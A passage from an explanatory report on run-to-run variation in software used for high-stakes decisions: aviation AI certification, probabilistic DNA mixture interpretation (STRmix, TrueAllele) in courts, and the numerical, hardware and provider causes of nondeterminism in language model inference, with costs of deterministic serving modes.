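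EASA told Halldale that, for now, it will not permit certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers must retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. EASA will also begin with less critical software, excluding levels A and B. Its proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper extending its technical guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

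The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The first approvals will concentrate on fixed models. In one early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network met the usual requirements for level D software, without relaxing any of them.

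The FAA has also described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. They include "sensitivity", the change in output when the input changes slightly, but not repeatability. They also include "precision", which the FAA defines as how closely a model's output agrees with the expected output. A metrologist would call that accuracy, and an applicant could report a high level of it without running any case twice.

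The joint standard that both regulators are waiting for, ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is late. In August 2025, its committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. By late October 2026, the standard was still a draft, with a target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The first edition will cover only supervised models that don't adapt in service, in software up to level C. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

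EUROCAE's description of the committee's task attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. The committee took a stricter view in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, which treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This view fits the models the draft covers, because they don't change after deployment. EASA and the committee thus avoid most of the problem of run-to-run variation by excluding the systems that would raise it. Neither framework offers much guidance on certifying a language model that samples its answers.

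### Why hardware gets a failure rate and software does not

Aviation regulators already accept that processors and sensors fail unpredictably, and they approve aircraft based on estimated failure rates. A developer might reasonably ask why a language model that errs on a small, known share of runs can't be approved the same way.

The usual explanation for this assumption is that software faults are systematic. If a flight computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, two independent computers will break down in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if both run a program with the same wrong formula, both will fail whenever a situation triggers the error. Under DO-178C, developers therefore can't convert a software level into a failure rate and use it in the aircraft's safety calculations.

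IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems in industry, also distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures, which it describes as related "in a deterministic way" to a cause. Engineers calculate rates for random hardware failures and control systematic failures through rigorous design and testing. The standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety levels.

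A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is more permissive about AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether developers can apply existing safety standards, can fill the gaps in them with additional methods, or have no known way to fill those gaps. This classification could allow a technique that aviation's first rules exclude, if its developer could show that additional methods control the risk. The related specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, goes beyond description and sets requirements.

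Language model errors have features of both categories of failure. A model's answers vary at random between runs, but the probability of a wrong answer depends on the case. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of runs for one case and 60% for another. Taking the majority of three independent runs lowers the error rate in the first case to 2.8% but raises it in the second to 65%. Repetition reduces the random part of the error, as a spare computer does for hardware, but it can't correct the model's tendency to get the second case wrong, because every copy of the model shares that tendency.

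The draft of ARP6983 treats graphics processors and other supporting hardware as subject to random failure, but it treats the model itself as ordinary software. Neither category clearly covers a model that works as designed but still gives a wrong answer on some runs.

A model that makes one decision a minute and errs once in 1,000 decisions makes 0.06 errors an hour, 60 million times the rate that regulators accept for catastrophic failures. No feasible amount of testing could show that a model meets the regulators' rate. The developer's argument has some force where errors are less serious. A lender might accept one error in 1,000, and about 3,000 error-free runs on representative applications would be enough to demonstrate that rate. The lender would still have to look separately at applicants for whom the model errs much more often than average.

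## DNA mixture software: a randomised calculation used in court

Aviation's first machine learning rules leave out software whose answers vary between runs, but forensic laboratories have relied on such software in criminal cases for more than a decade. When a swab from a weapon or a door handle holds DNA from several people, many laboratories interpret it with a program that makes random choices by design. Two runs on the same data usually give different figures for the strength of the evidence against a suspect, as the developers acknowledge.

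Forensic scientists call the method probabilistic genotyping. Two widely used programs are STRmix, which New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR, renamed PHF Science in 2025) introduced in 2012, and TrueAllele, from the US company Cybergenetics. An analyst prepares the data and reviews the output, and a judge or jury reaches the verdict. But jurors cannot calculate the program's figure themselves, so a very high one may largely settle whose DNA was on the weapon.

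### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

Forensic tests examine about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short piece of DNA repeats. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. Each allele is named after its number of repeats. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and measures it. Each allele appears as a peak on a chart, and more DNA produces a taller peak.

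Suppose a knife handle shows four peaks at one locus, tall ones at 10 and 12 and short ones at 14 and 15. If two people touched the knife, one probably has alleles 10 and 12 and left most of the DNA, while the other has 14 and 15. But peak heights vary by chance, so one person could have 10 and 14 and the other 12 and 15. Tiny samples are even harder to interpret because a real allele may fail to appear (drop-out), a stray one may turn up (drop-in), and the copying process creates small false peaks, called stutter, next to real ones.

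The likelihood ratio (LR) compares two explanations of the peaks:

LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) / P(peaks | an unknown person contributed instead)

Each probability is a sum over all possible combinations of genotypes (a genotype is one person's pair of alleles). A combination counts for more if it fits the peak heights well and if its genotypes are common. Suppose the suspect has alleles 14 and 15, the obvious combination gets 90% of the weight, and each possible genotype occurs in 2% of the population. The LR for this locus is then 0.9/0.02, or 45, so the peaks are 45 times as probable if he contributed as they are if someone else did. The programs treat loci as independent and multiply their ratios. Five loci like this one would give an LR of about 185 million.

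### Random sampling in place of an exact sum

The difficult part is finding the 90%. It depends on unknown quantities, such as how much DNA each person left and how far it has degraded, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with each additional contributor. STRmix and TrueAllele therefore estimate the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible explanations:

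1. The program guesses the genotypes and the amounts of DNA, predicts the peaks and calculates how well the prediction fits.
2. It changes the guess slightly at random.
3. If the new guess is more probable, the program moves to it. If the new guess is only half as probable, the program moves to it half the time and otherwise stays put.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times and discards the early steps. The weight of a combination is the share of the remaining steps that the walk spent on it.

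The walk would give exact weights only if it ran forever. Because it has to stop, walks started from different random seeds divide their time slightly differently and so give slightly different weights. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

The error can be large if the suspect's genotype has a very low weight at one locus. *Regression test of various versions of STRmix* (Bright, Morawitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a mixture in which the program gave a true contributor's genotype a weight of only 0.00015 at one locus. In 100,000 independent steps, that genotype would come up about 15 times, but 10 or 20 times would be unremarkable, and the LR would be twice as high with 20 as with 10. Steps in a walk also resemble the ones before them, so they carry less information than independent steps. If 100,000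 steps carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, about 22% of runs would miss the genotype altogether and might wrongly exclude the person.

### How far repeated runs differ

*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this variation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the FBI and ESR each interpreted the same 265 mixtures, using identical input files, software version and settings but different random seeds and computers. Each laboratory calculated 913 LRs for people who had contributed to the mixtures and 56,857 for people who had not.

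*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), NIST's review of the field by Butler, Iyer and colleagues, reports that more than 92% of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten across the three laboratories. The study's researchers ran the remaining profiles ten more times in one laboratory and used the program's diagnostics to trace the poor precision to five causes. They found that changing the computer added no variation. Only the seed made a difference, so the study in effect measured repeatability, although they describe it as a reproducibility study.

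Forensic scientists usually express such differences in log10 units, where one unit is a factor of ten. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* reports a standard deviation of 0.305 units, or a factor of two, between duplicate runs on 101 genotypes. Unlike a loan approval, the logarithm of an LR is continuous, so the repeatability limit from metrology applies, and it is 2.8 × 0.305, or about 0.85 units. If the errors are roughly normal, two runs should differ by more than a factor of seven only about 5% of the time. The 0.305 figure is an average, and the variation was generally greater for LRs of medium size.

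*Development and validation of open-source software for DNA mixture interpretation* reports slightly better results for a third program, on mixtures its developers chose. They ran 72 mixtures twice against true contributors. The two LRs were within a factor of two for 94.4% of the mixtures, and the largest difference was a factor of 3.4. For people who had not contributed, the largest difference was a factor of 10.7, but both of those LRs were far below one in a trillion, so either would have excluded the person.

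Some of this variation is avoidable. Susik, Schönborn and Sbalzarini (2022), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with strict convergence criteria reduces run-to-run variability*, used a sampler that follows the slope of the probability instead of stepping at random, and stopped it only when it met a strict test. They ran a four-person mixture 100 times under each of four ways of processing the data. The standard deviation was about a ninth to an eleventh of that in published STRmix results for the same sample, where LRs had differed up to tenfold. The program still took less than 35 minutes on four-person mixtures. Susik and colleagues conclude that loose stopping rules probably cause more of the variation than randomness does. Developers can therefore avoid tenfold differences, at least for mixtures like these.

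### When a factor of ten matters

An LR is not the probability that the suspect contributed. To get that probability, a juror would have to multiply the LR by the odds based on the other evidence. Suppose those odds are 1 to 10,000. The table shows what happens if a second run gives an LR ten times as high as the first.

| LR on the first run | Probability that he contributed | LR on the second run | Probability that he contributed |
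|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 99.999% | 10 billion | 99.9999% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 30,000 | 75% |

The difference in the first row wouldn't change a sensible juror's mind. In the second row, the seed determines whether a juror would conclude that the suspect probably left DNA on the knife or probably didn't. Butler and colleagues also accept that a difference of several orders of magnitude may not matter when the LR is above 10²⁰, but consider it more significant when the LR is below 100.

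Experts often translate the likelihood ratio (LR) into words, which creates cutoffs. On a scale from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, an LR between 100 and 1,000 is "moderately strong support" and one between 1,000 and 10,000 is "strong support". Susik and colleagues imagine a program whose log10 LR for one case averages 2.3, equivalent to an LR of about 200, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They put the chance of "strong support" from a single run at 73%, but that is the chance of an LR above 100. The chance of an LR above 1,000, which "strong support" requires, is about 8%. Even so, two runs would put the evidence in different categories about half the time.

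A laboratory that treats LRs below 1,000 as uninformative would face the same problem at its threshold. If an analyst in this example could run the program five times and report the highest result, the chance of reporting an LR above 1,000 would rise from 8% to 34%. As with repeated breath samples, a limit on reruns and a record of every attempt matter as much as the spread of the results.

### How laboratories manage the variation

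The FBI's quality standards require US laboratories to validate a method internally before using it in casework. A draft from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a group of North American forensic scientists who advise the FBI, explains how to do this for programs like STRmix. Under the draft, *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, a laboratory would test precision by analysing the same data several times. The mixtures would be as complex as those in its casework, and some would have many plausible genotypes. The laboratory could also vary the number of MCMC steps to see how many are needed. The results would help it decide how many repeat analyses to allow for one sample.

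SWGDAM sets no maximum for the spread, so two laboratories could accept different amounts of variation in the same kind of case. Mark Perlin, chief scientist at Cybergenetics, objects in *Comment on Proposed SWGDAM 2025 Guidelines for Internal PGS Validation* (2025) that the proposal centres on STRmix, his company's main rival, and doesn't discuss other approaches to validation. British guidance, *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, had already called SWGDAM's 2015 guidelines "very general in nature".

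Each laboratory needs to validate the programs itself because they depend on local conditions. A crime laboratory's procedure, *Analysis Interpretation of STR DNA Profiles* (2026), explains that STRmix uses variance estimates that come partly from the laboratory's own validation data. A laboratory with a different copying kit or measuring instrument may measure different peak heights from the same DNA.

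Software updates also require new tests. Bright and colleagues compared STRmix versions 2.5 and 2.9 on 71 mixtures, making 178 comparisons with known contributors. Most LRs were similar, but four changed greatly because the newer version handled drop-in differently. In three of these, the old version had wrongly excluded the contributor, while the new one gave LRs of about 100 million, 25 million and 1, which is neutral. In the fourth, the LR fell from 14 million to 2,300. The researchers conclude that most earlier validation work still applies, except for the unusual profiles that the changes were meant to address. That seems fair for the software as a whole, but in those four comparisons the new version changed the LR far more than a new seed normally would.

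#### Checking that a run has settled

To check an individual run, STRmix starts several random walks, or chains, and compares them using the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic. This is usually calculated by dividing the variance of all the chains' pooled values by the average variance within a chain, then taking the square root. If every chain has explored the same explanations, the two variances are nearly equal and the diagnostic is close to 1. A value of 1.2 means the pooled variance is 44% larger, which suggests that some chains are still exploring different explanations.

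According to Susik and colleagues, STRmix applies a version of this diagnostic to the overall fit of the model with a default threshold of 1.2, while GenoProof Mixture uses 1.05. The creators of the diagnostic recommended values below 1.1 for most purposes and stricter ones for critical problems, which surely include evidence in a criminal trial. Susik and colleagues also found that the overall fit could pass at 1.05 while individual quantities were still above 1.2. The diagnostic works on continuous quantities, such as the amount of DNA, so it can't check whether the chains agree about genotypes, on which the LR depends most directly.

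In its *Guidelines for the Use of Probabilistic Genotyping with Autosomal STR Typing Results* (2025), SWGDAM tells laboratories to decide which diagnostics to review, what range to expect and which values make an analysis unacceptable. An analyst who gets a bad value may correct the input file, reconsider the number of contributors or increase the number of steps. Laboratories should also have a policy on keeping records when they repeat an analysis.

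#### Lower bounds and recorded seeds

A laboratory can also report a figure that deliberately understates the evidence. Suppose a run gives an LR of 3 million and the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 log10 units. Subtracting 2.33 standard deviations gives a lower bound of about 600,000. A bound calculated this way should be no higher than the long-run value in 99% of runs. STRmix has included MCMC variation in its interval since version 2.3, along with uncertainty about how common the alleles are in the population.

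Bright, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Revisiting the STRmix™ likelihood ratio probability interval coverage considering multiple factors* that the bound for MCMC variation fell short of the desired 99% coverage. They point out that this bound is only one of several layers of caution in a typical calculation. Still, a laboratory that tells a court it has a 99% bound needs evidence that the bound achieves that coverage.

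A laboratory that records the seed and everything else that went into a run should be able to replay it, since the three-laboratory study found no effect from changing computers. SWGDAM's 2025 guidelines don't mention seeds. As with credit decisions, a replay would only confirm that the reported figure was genuine. A defence expert would learn more about how much to trust the figure from ten runs with new seeds.

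### Different programs and different analysts

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found probabilistic genotyping promising but considered its validity established only within limits, mainly for mixtures of up to three contributors in which the smallest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. PCAST also called for more testing by scientists independent of the developers. Bright, Richards and colleagues replied in *Internal validation of STRmix™* (2018) with validation results from multiple laboratories. The lead author worked for ESR, which co-developed STRmix, so the reply only partly met the call for independence.

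Butler and colleagues consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting DNA mixtures, but they found that the public validation data were not detailed enough for outsiders to judge the method's reliability. Several laboratories offered to show them unpublished data privately, but they declined because the public would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. In their view, anyone assessing reliability in a particular case needs results from known samples of similar complexity.

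They also argue that a sample has "no single, true likelihood ratio", because the ratio depends on the model and its assumptions. Greenspoon and colleagues (2024), whose work they summarise, made 152 comparisons between STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mixtures. The programs' results were within a factor of 100 of each other in 52% of comparisons and differed by more than a factor of 10,000 in 26%. Many of the large differences had little practical importance, and the researchers counted only 9% as informative. But for one mixture, STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 10 million in favour of the person being a contributor, while TrueAllele gave about 100 million against. The researchers attributed this gap mainly to how the programs treat missing alleles and stutter.

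A program can also be repeatable and badly wrong. A third program, EuroForMix, usually looks for the single set of values that best explains the peaks, so it should normally give the same answer each time. STRmix instead averages over many possible values. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023) identifies this difference in method as the main reason their results differ. For NIST's MIX13 exercise, the organisers invented a suspect who shared alleles with the true contributors at every locus, and 74 of 108 laboratories wrongly included this person. In results that Susik and colleagues collected, EuroForMix gave an LR of about 2.8 million in favour of including the false suspect, while STRmix gave about 1.7 billion against. Both calculations assumed three contributors, although there were four. With the correct number, Susik and colleagues' own highly repeatable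 program still gave an LR of about 430 in favour.

The analyst's choices often matter more than the seed. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation*, participants who calculated a likelihood ratio (LR) for a sample with little DNA got values from 20,000 to 8 million, and five others excluded the suspect or called the comparison inconclusive. The exercise ranked the assumed number of contributors as the largest cause of the differences and run-to-run variation as the smallest.

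Measuring the DNA again can change the LR even more. Ward and colleagues (2022), whose study is also in NIST's review, tested 30 samples with both a rapid DNA instrument and the standard laboratory process. For nine of them, the LRs appeared to differ by a factor of at least 10 billion. A lower bound that covers only MCMC variation leaves out these larger sources of disagreement.

Courts have disagreed about the implications. In *Wisconsin v. Troy Williams*, a judge refused to admit STRmix evidence, and the differences between experts' likelihood ratios were part of the discussion. Defendants have also asked to inspect the source code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order, before a hearing on the method's reliability. Cybergenetics had argued that the code was a trade secret and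 that validation studies were a better test of the program.

Validation studies show how a program performs on known samples, but they can miss an error that arises only in rare circumstances, as the Alcotest's memory error did. Code review is also limited, because the LR depends on population databases and laboratory-specific settings as well as the code, as *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) explains. A defence expert therefore needs access to those too.

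### What a language model developer could borrow

A bank that uses a language model could adopt several of these practices without understanding why the model's decisions vary. It could run the model repeatedly on its own applications, using its own instructions and settings, and disclose how often the decisions differ. It could also limit reruns and record each one.

A conservative figure is harder to define in lending than in a criminal trial, where a lower LR favours the defendant and most legal systems would rather err in that direction. A bank could refuse an applicant automatically only if all ten runs produced a refusal, and send mixed results to a loan officer. This would protect applicants from refusal by chance, but a similar rule for approvals might be needed to protect people who can't afford the repayments. The bank would have to decide which error is worse before it could call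 either rule conservative.

The biggest difference is that STRmix uses randomness to estimate weights that have exact but unknown mathematical values once an analyst has entered the data and settings. Two runs that disagree are two estimates of the same values. Longer runs should bring the estimates closer together, and diagnostics can often show when a run has stopped too soon.

A language model's decision is not an estimate of a number that anyone has specified. A thousand runs might show that the model approves an application 60% of the time, but that figure only describes how the model responds to a particular file and set of instructions. Nobody derived it from a stated theory of creditworthiness, so making it more precise with further runs wouldn't help the bank predict whether the applicant will repay. The assumptions behind STRmix may also be wrong, but an opposing expert can identify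 them and challenge them one at a time.

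## Why language models vary from run to run, and what removing the variation costs

A laboratory that has recorded the seed should be able to replay a STRmix run, but controlling a language model's random choices may not be enough to make its output repeatable. A bank that sets the temperature to zero can still get two different texts for Dana Reed's loan application, because other things may change between runs.

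| Source of variation | What might differ between two runs on Dana's file | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws different tokens | Temperature zero, or a fixed seed |
| Numerical effects | The server is handling a different number of other requests | Software that always adds numbers in the same order |
| Hardware | The file goes to another type of chip, or to four chips instead of two | Fixed hardware, or arithmetic that gives the same result on all of it |
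| Provider changes | The provider has updated its servers or retired the model | Running the model in-house |
| Changing inputs | A web search returns a different page | Saving the search results and reusing them |

### How rounding leads to a different text

A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

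Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 add up to 1 in one order and to about 1.008 in another.

The order of addition can change with the number of requests a server processes together. The server groups requests from different users into a batch and runs them on a graphics processor (GPU). Programs called kernels divide the work among the GPU's cores. Say a GPU has four cores, and each request needs a sum of eight numbers. If four requests are waiting, each core can add all eight numbers for one request. If only one is waiting, that method would leave three cores idle, so the kernel may instead give each core two numbers to add and then add the four results. Both methods add the same numbers, but in a different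 order, so the rounding may differ.

Dana's result can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identify this as the main reason that language models vary at temperature zero. The kernels that generate text rarely let the order of addition depend on which core finishes first, though that had been the usual explanation for the variation and is the one Yuan and colleagues give. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time.

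Keeping the batch constant does not always make results repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a calculation was repeated on an Nvidia GH200 chip with nothing changed, the results matched exactly at only 30% of positions in the text. The paper traces the problem to one software library. With that library disabled, every position matched and the model generated text just as quickly. An operator therefore still has to test its own installation.

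These numerical differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run produced "know" and the second produced "have".

Near-ties between the two most probable tokens are uncommon at any one position. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.6 million positions and found that at about 1% of them, the top token was at most about a tenth more probable than the runner-up. But the chance that two runs diverge grows with the length of the answer. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing differently at each position, they will diverge in about 10% of 100-token answers, 63% of 1,000-token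 answers and 99% of 5,000-token answers.

### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random would match word for word at most 8% of the time.

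All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Both are correct, and a reader would learn much the same from either, but an evaluator who compared whole texts would count them as a disagreement.

The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, whose numerical result for a request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. The new kernels keep the order of addition fixed, even when this leaves some cores idle. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and two groups of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, with the remainder in the last group. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

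For a bank, a model's final decision matters more than its wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how often wording and final answers changed when two models were given 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B, the wording changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final answer on 33 (2.5%). For Llama 3.1 70B, the wording changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed nearly all of these changes. Mathematics problems have one right answer, so the rate could be quite different for borderline loan applications.

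### Numerical precision and reasoning models

In their NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well as the batch size. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32.

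The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answers to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The two models without long reasoning had a standard deviation of accuracy below 2 points.

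The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, because each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, but the model produced different texts under different configurations for more than 90% of those problems.

The researchers then repeated the tests in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. The standard deviation on AIME'24 fell to zero, and only 2.2% of the 500 problems produced different texts. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so they propose LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of problems produced different texts.

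Greater precision makes rounding errors smaller, so they reverse fewer near-ties, but the order of addition can still vary. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues found that making the errors ten times smaller makes reversals about ten times rarer, and that no level of precision eliminates them. Greater precision may be enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but a lender that has told a court its decisions are exactly repeatable would need a fixed order of addition.

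### The cost of a deterministic mode

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab measured the time to answer 1,000 short requests with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better kernel for one step took 42.

The standard software in that test was vLLM. SGLang, the other widely used open-source program for serving language models, added a deterministic mode within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. The mode also accepts a seed, so a model can sample at a temperature above zero and still give the same answer each time. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the default seed is 42 for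 every request. A bank that kept the default would use the same seed for all its applicants, perhaps without realising it.

Later measurements of the slowdown from deterministic modes vary widely. Xin and colleagues ran two larger models on four GPUs and compared the time per generated token with that under the standard settings. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long, depending on the load, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme ratios came from servers with a backlog of requests. With a smaller model on one GPU, SGLang's mode was only 39–49% slower, close to the figure at its launch.

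Much of the slowdown affects other users of the same server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The system it proposes generates text with the fast kernels, checks the tokens with a fixed-order calculation, and redoes any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by up to 74%. Its simpler approach pads every batch to a fixed size so that the ordinary kernels always add numbers in the same order.

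Detent, Xin and colleagues' system, has the lowest overhead of these. A server normally chooses and configures its kernels according to the batch. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant once those choices are fixed, so Detent fixes only the choices that depend on the batch and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic. In the developers' own tests, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. Performance can suffer if the traffic changes, and one configuration took four times as long as a properly tuned one when used for a different kind of work. Still, the large slowdowns seem to come mostly from unoptimised software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports building batch-invariant kernels into its own model's software with "minimal performance overhead".

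A lender that runs its own server and processes one application at a time may not need special kernels. The batch size never changes, so ordinary kernels should usually give repeatable results, provided the server doesn't reuse stored calculations from earlier requests. At 20 seconds per application, one GPU could process 1,000 applications in under six hours. This approach would be impractical for a public chat service with millions of users.

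### Whether the deterministic modes work on every model

Turning on a batch-invariant mode does not guarantee identical results. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as beta and lists the models on which the developers have tested it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both programs' modes with two kernel options each. They changed the batch, how the server split the prompt and how it used stored calculations, then compared the model's token scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list, all four failed some comparisons of every kind, and one vLLM set-up matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches.

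A mismatch in the scores often leaves the chosen token unchanged, so these results overstate how often the text would differ. They still show that a certifier should ask for a test of the exact model and settings the bank will use. Xin and colleagues also found that sampling with a seed in SGLang's mode stopped being repeatable when another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

Qin and colleagues went beyond testing and wrote a formal definition of determinism. A system meets it if, for a fixed model and set-up, the same prompt and sampling state always give bit-identical scores at every output position. They then built a serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that it meets the definition, subject to stated assumptions about the compiler and other components. This resembles the formal verification of ACAS Xu, but it covers the software that runs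 the model instead of the model's advice. Vosti is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode but faster than vLLM's on the workloads tested.

### Changing the hardware

A deterministic mode generally makes results repeatable on one set-up but doesn't guarantee that they are reproducible on another. Xin and colleagues state that Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, so a bank that replaced its GPUs would have to expect some outputs to change.

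Different types of GPU use different kernels, and their circuits round differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems at temperature zero, using Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and the problem set, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With the researchers' own kernels, which perform the main calculations in 32 bits and in the same order on every GPU, the text differed on only one problem, and the final answer to that problem was the same. These kernels were also 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. So far the evidence covers only small models on single Nvidia GPUs.

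The number of GPUs matters because a large model may be spread over several GPUs that each calculate part of a sum. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this with a method that always adds the numbers in the same tree order, first neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those sums, and so on. The additions are the same whether two GPUs each take half of the tree or four each take a quarter.

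A bank with servers in Dublin and Frankfurt has two options for making their results match. It can install identical hardware and software in both places, which is simple but ties it to one type of chip, or it can use slower kernels that don't depend on the chip. Either way, it should rerun a set of stored customer applications whenever it changes the hardware, much as the FAA expects developers to retest a program when they move it to a new processor.

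### What commercial providers promise

Many companies use a language model through an application programming interface (API), so they have no control over the batches, kernels or chips on the provider's servers. OpenAI offers a seed setting but promises only a "best effort" at returning the same result. Each response includes a fingerprint that identifies the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI acknowledges a small chance of a different response. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, says some variation is "not uncommon" in these conditions, especially in long responses. LangChain, in its documentation for Google's models, also describes the seed as a best effort.

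Customers seem to be losing some of the controls they had. A user on OpenAI's forum pointed out in *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API* that the company's newer interface had no seed setting. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for developers, results are not fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Anthropic has since removed the temperature setting from its API, and the version dated 21 October 2026 returns an error to anyone who tries to set it, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Customers who use the reseller OpenRouter may not see the error, because OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A bank could therefore request temperature zero, get ordinary sampling, and record the wrong setting.

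Providers let customers choose a specific model version, which protects them from an unannounced switch to a new model, but each version is available only for a limited time. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on 30 November 2026. Cloud companies that sell the same models can set their own schedules. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page lists a "legacy period" of at least six months for that model.

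These periods are short compared with the time limits in credit law. If a bank had used Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API to refuse Dana in November 2026, Regulation B would require it to keep her application until December 2028, but it could not have rerun the model even a month after the refusal. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again, but a bank can't rely on having access in time for an appeal.

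An organisation that controls the whole serving system can therefore get exact repeatability, but an API customer usually can't. To get that control, a bank would have to host a model whose weights it can download, such as Llama or Qwen, and keep a copy of the weights, software and settings. An API customer can save every input and output, which proves what the model wrote about Dana but doesn't let the customer reproduce it. The customer can also run the same case repeatedly to measure how much the decisions vary, though the measurement may become outdated when the provider changes its servers.

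### Changing inputs and repeated errors

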